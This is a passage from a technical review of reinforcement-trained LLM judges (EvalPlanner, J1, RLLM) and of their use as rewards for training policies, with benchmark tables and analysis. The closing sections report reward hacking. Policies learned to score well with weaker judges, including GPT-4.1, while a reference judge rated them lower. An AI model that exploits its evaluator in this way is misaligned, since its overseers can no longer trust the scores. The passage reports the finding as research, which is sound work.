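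That conclusion is an inference from EvalPlanner's published formula, and Saha and colleagues do not draw it. They write that the traces vary in both plan and execution, and that making pairs for every plan helps the model learn to write better plans. The plans do vary across the dataset, but in the formula the chosen and rejected traces in each pair share a plan, so no pair contrasts a good plan with a bad one. If the researchers' code also paired traces with different plans, the argument would not apply to those pairs.

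The judge's plans can still improve in other ways. Fine-tuning in the first stage trains the model to write the plans in the selected traces. If the researchers sampled evenly from all correct traces, a plan that led to eight correct verdicts was four times as likely to enter the training set as one that led to two. DPO can also change the plans indirectly, because the same weights produce both the plan and the execution. The researchers could have trained the choice of plan directly by pairing a correct trace with an incorrect one that used a different plan, but a good plan would then sometimes count as bad because of an error in its execution.

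### Results on benchmarks

The table compares both versions of EvalPlanner with their seed models and with Skywork-Critic, a judge built on Llama-3.1-70B and trained on 80,000 preference pairs. The last two rows give position-consistent accuracy.

| Benchmark | Llama 3.1 seed | EvalPlanner, Llama 3.1 | Llama 3.3 seed | EvalPlanner, Llama 3.3 | Skywork-Critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 84.0 | 93.9 | 85.4 | 93.8 | 93.3 |
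| RM-Bench | 64.9 | 80.0 | 69.5 | 82.1 | 74.1 |
| FollowBenchEval | 44.4 | 56.6 | 52.2 | 65.4 | 52.2 |
| JudgeBench | 50.3 | 50.9 | 48.6 | 56.6 | 57.1 |

EvalPlanner scored 93.9 on RewardBench, the highest of the generative reward models in the paper. It beat Skywork-Critic by only 0.6 points, but it used about 22,000 synthetic pairs. One round of DPO on the first 5,000 pairs gave a score of 92.3, and one round on all 22,000 gave 92.5. The extra data added little until the researchers split the training into two rounds and had the improved judge write new traces for the second.

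The gain on RM-Bench is more convincing. On its hard subset, where answers are detailed and well formatted, the Llama 3.3 version of EvalPlanner scored 84.3 and Skywork-Critic scored 73.1. This suggests that style affects EvalPlanner's verdicts less, although the researchers tested each pair in only one order.

Saha and colleagues created FollowBenchEval to test judges on instructions with several constraints, such as a word limit combined with a required format. It has 205 pairs of answers, each with one that meets every constraint and one that doesn't. The same small model wrote both answers, so a judge can infer little from differences in style. The researchers emphasise their judge's 13-point lead over Skywork-Critic (65.4 against 52.2), but that version of their judge is built on the newer Llama 3.3, which scored 52.2 before any training. When both judges were built on Llama 3.1, the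 lead was 4.4 points, or nine pairs. On instructions with five constraints, where planning should be especially useful, the two judges both scored 48.5.

On JudgeBench, EvalPlanner did not beat Skywork-Critic, and the version based on Llama 3.1 scored barely higher than its seed model. On PPE, training Llama 3.3 raised its score for recognising correct answers from 65.7 to 70.2, but its agreement with human preferences stayed almost the same, going from 65.9 to 65.6.

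Training raised the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B's RewardBench score from 69.5 to 83.0. Most of the gain came from the difficult chat pairs, where accuracy rose from 46.1 to 84.0, while accuracy on ordinary chat fell from 92.7 to 85.5. Many of the difficult pairs resemble the altered-instruction pairs used in training. Whitehouse and colleagues also report clear gains on RM-Bench (from 54.0 to 68.1) and FollowBenchEval (from 30.2 to 45.3), but slightly lower scores on JudgeBench (from 32.3 to 30.2) and on both parts of PPE.

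### How much the plan contributes

To find out which parts of the method mattered, Saha and colleagues trained versions of the Llama 3.1 judge on 2,500 MATH problems and tested them on RewardBench.

| Training | RewardBench |
|---|---|
| None | 84.0 |
| Verdict only, with no written reasoning | 86.2 |
| Fine-tuning on plans, executions and verdicts | 86.8 |
| The same fine-tuning, followed by DPO | 90.5 |

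Fine-tuning on written reasoning scored only 0.6 points higher than training on verdicts alone, and DPO added another 3.7 points. If the argument about shared plans is right, much of the gain from DPO came from carrying out plans better.

The researchers also compared kinds of plan. Free plans scored 86.8, lists of verification questions 84.8, and lists of criteria 83.9, slightly below the untrained model. The free-plan score matches that of the fine-tuned judge before DPO, so they probably made the comparison at that stage. These results are evidence that the form of the plan matters, at least when the training problems are all mathematical.

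A free-form plan can contain part of the solution, because the planning prompt suggests including a step-by-step reference answer where appropriate. In one example, a triangle with a 14° angle at A is inscribed in a circle with AB as its diameter, and the task is to find the angle at B. In its plan, the judge works out that the angle at C is 90° and then uses the sum of the angles, which leads to the answer, 76°. A list of criteria such as accuracy and clarity would not have led the judge to solve the problem first. The advantage of free-form plans may therefore come partly from solving the problem before reading the answers.

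Another experiment varied the number of traces. With four executions per plan, increasing the number of plans from three to five raised the score from 88.8 to 89.3. Keeping five plans and increasing the executions per plan from four to eight raised it to 90.5. The larger gain from extra executions fits the argument about DPO, but doubling the executions also increases the number of possible training pairs more than adding two plans does.

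None of these experiments isolates the effect of planning. That would require a comparison with a judge trained with DPO on the same answer pairs that reasons freely instead of writing and executing a plan. The closest later evidence comes from J1, which uses reinforcement learning. Whitehouse and colleagues found there that a prompt asking for a plan made little difference.

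## Reinforcement learning for judges, and judges as rewards

EvalPlanner's judge trains on traces that earlier versions of it wrote. For J1, Whitehouse and colleagues used reinforcement learning, so the judge writes new judgments throughout training and receives a reward for each one. A program has to compute that reward. If the researchers have constructed a pair of answers so that they know which is better, the program only has to compare the judge's verdict with the label. This works even for instructions whose answers no program can check, such as a request for a tactful letter of condolence.

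Suppose a user asks for a letter to a colleague whose father has died, and the rejected answer is a well-written letter to a colleague who has lost her job. The judge earns the reward if it prefers the condolence letter, and the program that assigns the reward never has to assess either letter's prose. Whitehouse and colleagues could therefore use the same reward for about 17,000 WildChat instructions and 5,000 mathematics problems, with pairs made in the same way as EvalPlanner's. If a label is wrong, however, training rewards the judge for the wrong verdict.

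### Rewards for correctness and consistency

The correctness reward is 1 for a right verdict and 0 for a wrong one. The consistency reward is 1 only if the judge gives the right verdict for both orders of a response pair.

Suppose the judge writes eight judgments of a pair, four in each order, and gets one wrong in each order. With the correctness reward, GRPO gives each of the six right verdicts an advantage of +0.58 and each of the two wrong ones −1.73, as in the earlier example.

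For the consistency reward, suppose the program matches each judgment with one made in the opposite order, and the two mistakes fall in different matches. Only two of the four matches are then right in both orders. The rewards have a mean and standard deviation of 0.5, so the four judgments in those two matches have an advantage of +1 and the other four have −1. Training now discourages two of the right verdicts because the judge got the same pair wrong in the other order.

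The table shows the effect on a judge built on Llama-3.1-8B. PPE Correctness is the part of PPE that tests whether a judge recognises correct answers.

| Training | PPE Correctness: right in both orders | PPE Correctness: verdict changes | JudgeBench: right in both orders | JudgeBench: verdict changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30.2% | 44.1% | 32.3% | 37.4% |
| Correctness reward, one random order | 38.3% | 36.7% | 36.6% | 32.9% |
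| Correctness reward, both orders | 39.1% | 36.8% | 42.0% | 27.7% |
| Consistency reward | 43.9% | 28.7% | 45.4% | 26.0% |

The consistency reward made the judge more consistent but no more accurate when tested in a single order, where it scored 58.4% on PPE Correctness with the reward and 59.2% without it. The judge also kept some position bias. On JudgeBench, it was right on 52.3% of pairs in one order and 64.6% in the other. In their main comparison, Whitehouse and colleagues report scores for this model that match the version without the consistency reward.

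They also tried giving wrong verdicts a negative reward. In GRPO this should make no difference as long as every judgment contains a verdict, because rewards of 1 and −1 produce the same advantages as rewards of 1 and 0. But the judge trained this way averaged 60.4 across five benchmarks instead of 61.8, and scored 42.0 on FollowBenchEval instead of 48.3, so two training runs may differ by this much by chance.

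### How J1 compares with EvalPlanner

Both 70-billion-parameter judges in the table are built on Llama 3.3. Qwen3-32B is Alibaba's open model, which already reasons in writing before it answers. The last column is for the version of J1 that Whitehouse and colleagues trained on both pairwise and pointwise judging.

| Benchmark | EvalPlanner, Llama 70B | J1, Llama 70B | Qwen3-32B before training | J1, Qwen3-32B |
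|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPE Correctness | 70.2 | 72.9 | 66.5 | 76.8 |
| RewardBench | 93.8 | 93.3 | 90.9 | 93.6 |
| RM-Bench | 82.1 | 82.7 | 88.1 | 90.3 |
| JudgeBench | 56.6 | 60.0 | 70.8 | 71.4 |
| FollowBenchEval | 65.4 | 69.3 | 70.0 | 77.1 |

On PPE Correctness, J1 scored 2.7 points higher with reinforcement learning than EvalPlanner did with two rounds of DPO on the same kind of data. The difference was larger for Llama-3.1-8B, where J1 scored 59.2 and EvalPlanner 52.8. On RewardBench, J1 did not improve on EvalPlanner at 70 billion parameters. On JudgeBench, training improved Qwen3-32B by only 0.6 points, or two more pairs judged correctly. The base model mattered more there, since Qwen3-32B with no training as a judge scored almost 11 points higher than the trained Llama judge, which is twice its size.

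Training also did little to improve agreement with human preferences. PPE's overall score is the average of its correctness and human-preference scores, so the published figures imply that J1 raised Llama 70B's human-preference score only from 65.9 to 66.3. Its correctness score rose by 7.2 points. The training pairs may explain the difference. Their rejected answers either address a different instruction or reach a wrong result, so few pairs would teach a judge which of two sound answers people prefer.

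The 8B judge averaged 62.1 with a prompt that asks it to plan its evaluation and then carry out the plan, and 61.8 with the default prompt, which asks it to think before deciding. The default prompt also asks for evaluation criteria and, when helpful, a reference answer, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of planning. With both prompts, the judge sees the answers before it starts writing.

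One of J1's judgments shows how it uses a reference answer. The task is to add up the sums of all two-element subsets of {1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6}. J1 first solves the problem itself. Each number appears in five subsets and the six numbers add up to 21, so the total is 5 × 21 = 105. J1 then confirms that answer A reaches 105 and finds the addition error in answer B. Its approach is similar to EvalPlanner's solution of the triangle problem, but without a separate plan.

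### Scoring one answer at a time

Whitehouse and colleagues also trained pointwise judges, although their data contained no scores for individual answers. They had the judge score each answer in a pair from 0 to 10 without seeing the other, and gave it a reward of 1 if the preferred answer scored higher. Scores of 7.4 and 6.1 get the same reward as 3.0 and 2.9, because the label records only which answer is better.

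Pointwise judges avoid position bias but can produce ties. On PPE Correctness, the pointwise version of J1-Llama-70B ranked 65.0% of pairs correctly and tied on 13.7%, while the pairwise version was right in both orders on 61.2%. The pointwise score counts every tie as a failure. Breaking the ties at random would make the pointwise judge right on about 71.9% of pairs, close to the pairwise judge's 72.9% and 72.3% in the two orders. The two versions therefore seem about equally good at identifying the better answer.

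Averaging several scores is a more useful way to settle most ties. Taking the mean of 32 scores per answer raised the pointwise judge's accuracy to 74.8%, while a majority vote of 32 verdicts raised the pairwise judge's only to 73.7%. Training one model on both tasks also helped. The combined judge, based on Qwen3-32B, got 70.6% of pairs right when it scored answers separately, compared with 69.3% for a judge trained only to do that.

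### Does written reasoning beat a score?

DeepSeek's scalar judge scored higher than its generative one on PPE Correctness. This is evidence against having judges write out their reasoning, especially since DeepSeek had first fine-tuned the generative model on 1.27 million examples of judging.

J1 allows a closer comparison, because Whitehouse and colleagues also trained a scalar reward model on the same pairs, starting from the same Llama-3.1-8B. Across five benchmarks, J1 averaged 69.2 and the scalar model 66.6. The largest difference, 58.5 against 51.1, was on a benchmark that the paper labels RM-Bench. This is probably JudgeBench, since J1's RM-Bench score elsewhere in the paper is 73.4 and the two columns appear to be swapped. Written reasoning therefore added about two and a half points on average in this experiment, and most of that came from this one benchmark, which has difficult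 pairs.

Other groups developed reinforcement-trained judges at about the same time, including DeepSeek-GRM, JudgeLRM, RM-R1 and the Reward Reasoning Model. In *J4R*, Xu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) changed GRPO to make a judge less sensitive to the order of the answers. They also introduced ReasoningJudgeBench, which covers kinds of reasoning that earlier benchmarks omit. Their seven-billion-parameter judge matched or beat larger GRPO-trained judges on both JudgeBench and the new benchmark. It outperformed OpenAI's GPT-4o, a 2024 model, by 6.7%.

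RewardBench no longer separates the best judges well. Six of the judges in Whitehouse and colleagues' comparison scored between 92.4 and 93.6. JudgeBench is harder, and OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7 on it, while the best J1 model scored 71.4. These rankings date from 2025 and don't include the much stronger general models released since. On RewardBench 2, the leading public reward model in early 2026 was Skywork-Reward-V2, a scalar model with eight billion parameters.

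### Using the judge to train another model

A judge that scores well on a benchmark may still be a poor source of rewards, because the benchmark's answers are fixed while a policy changes in response to the judge. Whitehouse, Saha and colleagues tested J1-style judges as rewards in *RLLM* (March 2026). Whitehouse and Saha are joint first authors, and the work is also part of the longer paper by Aggarwal and colleagues.

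The policy was Qwen3-1.7B, a small model that Alibaba had already trained heavily on mathematics. The experiment had two stages:

1. The policy wrote 16 answers to each of a set of mathematics problems. GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, labelled each answer correct or incorrect. The researchers used a balanced set of 18,774 answers to train Qwen3-32B as a pointwise judge, with a reward of 1 whenever its score matched the teacher's label.
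2. The policy then trained on 3,000 other problems. It wrote eight answers to each, the judge scored them without a reference answer, and GRPO used only the scores.

The labels in RLLM come from a stronger model's judgments rather than from how each pair was constructed. The problems were hard to check with a program, for example because the answer is an equation that can be written in several forms.

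The table gives the policy's average score on five math competitions and its score on a set of physics problems. Both scores measure agreement with known answers, so a policy can't raise them just by writing answers that its own judge rates highly.

| Source of the reward | Mathematics | Physics |
|---|---|---|
| None (policy before training) | 35.2 | 15.6 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, scalar, 8B | 36.0 | 16.9 |
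| AceMath-7B-RM, scalar, 7B | 36.1 | 16.2 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, no training as a judge | 38.8 | 17.8 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, trained on its own answers | 37.8 | 15.1 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, no training as a judge | 41.3 | 16.4 |
| Qwen3-32B, no training as a judge | 41.9 | 16.5 |
| Qwen3-32B, trained on the policy's answers | 43.4 | 18.8 |

The scalar models barely improved the policy. Qwen3-1.7B did better as a judge of its own answers than scalar models more than four times as large, so size doesn't explain their weak results. But Llama-3.1-8B in the same role raised the mathematics score only to 35.7, so reasoning in writing was not enough on its own. The researchers did not report results for a scalar model trained on the same 18,774 labels, which would have shown how much of the advantage comes from the reasoning and how much from the data.

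RLLM also did better than rule-based checking. When reference answers were available, a policy trained with rewards from the checker Math-Verify scored 35.7, while one trained with rewards from a trained judge given those answers scored 43.2. Most of that gap comes from the choice of problems, since the scores were 39.6 and 40.9 on problems that Math-Verify can check reliably.

### When a better judge helps

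Training raised the 32B judge's accuracy on the policy's answers from 70.3% to 81.1%. The 1.7B judge, which trained on its own answers, went from 56.6% to 56.9%, and the policy it rewarded did slightly worse than with the untrained judge. The researchers conclude that the judge has to be considerably more capable than the policy. This suggests a limit on how much a model can improve by learning to judge itself, although the 1.7B model still raised its mathematics score by 3.6 points with its untrained self as the judge.

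A large gain in the judge's accuracy produced only a small gain in the policy. An 11-point increase in the 32B judge's accuracy raised the policy's mathematics score by 1.5 points, with a gain of 6.6 points on one competition and a loss of 3.5 on another. Access to reference answers raised the trained judge's accuracy from 81.1% to 92.4%, but the resulting policy scored 43.2 instead of 43.4. Whitehouse and colleagues point out that if the policy's answers to a problem are all right or all wrong, it can learn nothing from them, even with a perfect judge.

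The source of the judge's training answers also mattered. The researchers trained two more versions of the 32B judge, one on answers from Llama-3.1-8B and one on answers from Qwen3-8B. Both became more accurate on new answers from those models. But when used as rewards for Qwen3-1.7B, they produced policies that scored 41.1 and 40.4, slightly below the 41.9 from the judge with no training. A judge probably benefits from training on the mistakes of the policy it rewards, but chance could account for part of these small differences.

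Aggarwal and colleagues found a larger mismatch between a checker's accuracy and its value in training. They compared checkers with human labels on 168 answers where Math-Verify and o3 disagreed, then used the same checkers to train Qwen3-4B-Base. General-verifier, a small model, matched the human labels on 82.7% of these answers, and Math-Verify matched them on only 6.0%. Yet the policy trained with general-verifier averaged 9.5 across several benchmarks, below its starting score of 13.3, while the policy trained with Math-Verify averaged 16.3. GPT-OSS-120B matched the labels on 95.2% of the answers, and the policy trained with it averaged 31.8. The 168 answers are an unusually hard test for Math-Verify, but the result for general-verifier suggests that a fairly accurate checker can still make a policy worse.

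For open-ended instructions, the RLLM researchers tested only judges without J1 training, so they did not test whether training a judge on the policy's own answers helps with such instructions. Qwen3-1.7B compared pairs of its own answers to 1,000 WildChat prompts, and its length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 rose from 37.5% to 43.9%. Using Skywork-Reward-V2 gave 43.0%. Scoring answers one at a time, instead of comparing every pair, gave 40.1%.

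### Reasoning judges on open-ended tasks

Liu and colleagues examined open-ended tasks in more detail, also in March 2026. They used gpt-oss-120b, the same model that labelled RLLM's data, as a reference judge. It scored about 164,000 answers from 0 to 9, and the researchers trained smaller Qwen3 judges to reproduce its scores. Some of these judges gave only a score. Others first learned to imitate the reference judge's written reasoning and then trained with GRPO. Their reward depended on the distance between their score ŝ and the reference score s:

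reward = (81 − (ŝ − s)²) / 81

A judge that gives 5 when the reference score is 7 earns a reward of 0.95, whereas J1's correctness reward gives no partial credit. The researchers used the trained judges to train three policies of four to eight billion parameters each. The reference judge then scored the policies' answers to 1,000 new instructions.

The table shows how closely the judges agreed with the reference judge and what happened to their policies. An agreement score of 100 is perfect, and 0 is what chance would produce.

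| Judge | Agreement with the reference judge | Policies' scores from the reference judge |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B, score only | 87.8 | Fell late in training |
| Qwen3-14B, score only, with a rubric for each instruction | 89.7 | Fell late in training |
| Qwen3-4B, reasoning, GRPO only | 85.1 | Fell late in training |
| Qwen3-4B, reasoning, imitation and GRPO | 85.9 | High at the end |
| Qwen3-8B, reasoning, imitation and GRPO | 89.3 | High at the end |

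Agreement with the reference judge on fixed answers predicted these outcomes poorly. The 14B judge with rubrics had the closest agreement, but policies trained against it still learned to score well with it while the reference judge rated them lower. The rubrics came from the reference judge, gpt-oss-120b. Meta's *Unified Post-Training via On-Policy-Trained Language Model as a Reward Model*, a summary of RLLM, presents rubrics as a special case of reasoning judges, which can apply such criteria without a written list. In Liu and colleagues' experiment, written rubrics did not make up for a lack of reasoning.

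Longer reasoning also helped. Versions of the 8B judge that wrote about 43, 200 and 980 tokens per judgment reached agreement of 79.9, 86.0 and 89.3, and the version that reasoned longest produced the policies that scored highest under the reference judge.

The failure of the judges trained only with GRPO is relevant to J1 and RLLM, whose judges also don't imitate a teacher's reasoning. However, the GRPO-only judges had four or eight billion parameters and assessed open-ended answers, while RLLM's best judge had 32 billion and assessed mathematics.

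Liu and colleagues also tested a Llama-3.1-8B policy on Arena-Hard, with GPT-4.1 as the judge. After training with the 4B reasoning judge, the policy scored 89.6% on creative writing, ahead of Gemini 2.5 at 85.2%. When trained with a pairwise reasoning judge, it scored 90.8% on creative writing and 86.2% on hard prompts, close to o3's 92.4% and 86.8%. The policies achieved these scores largely by exploiting weaknesses in the judges, including GPT-4.1, rather than by giving better answers.
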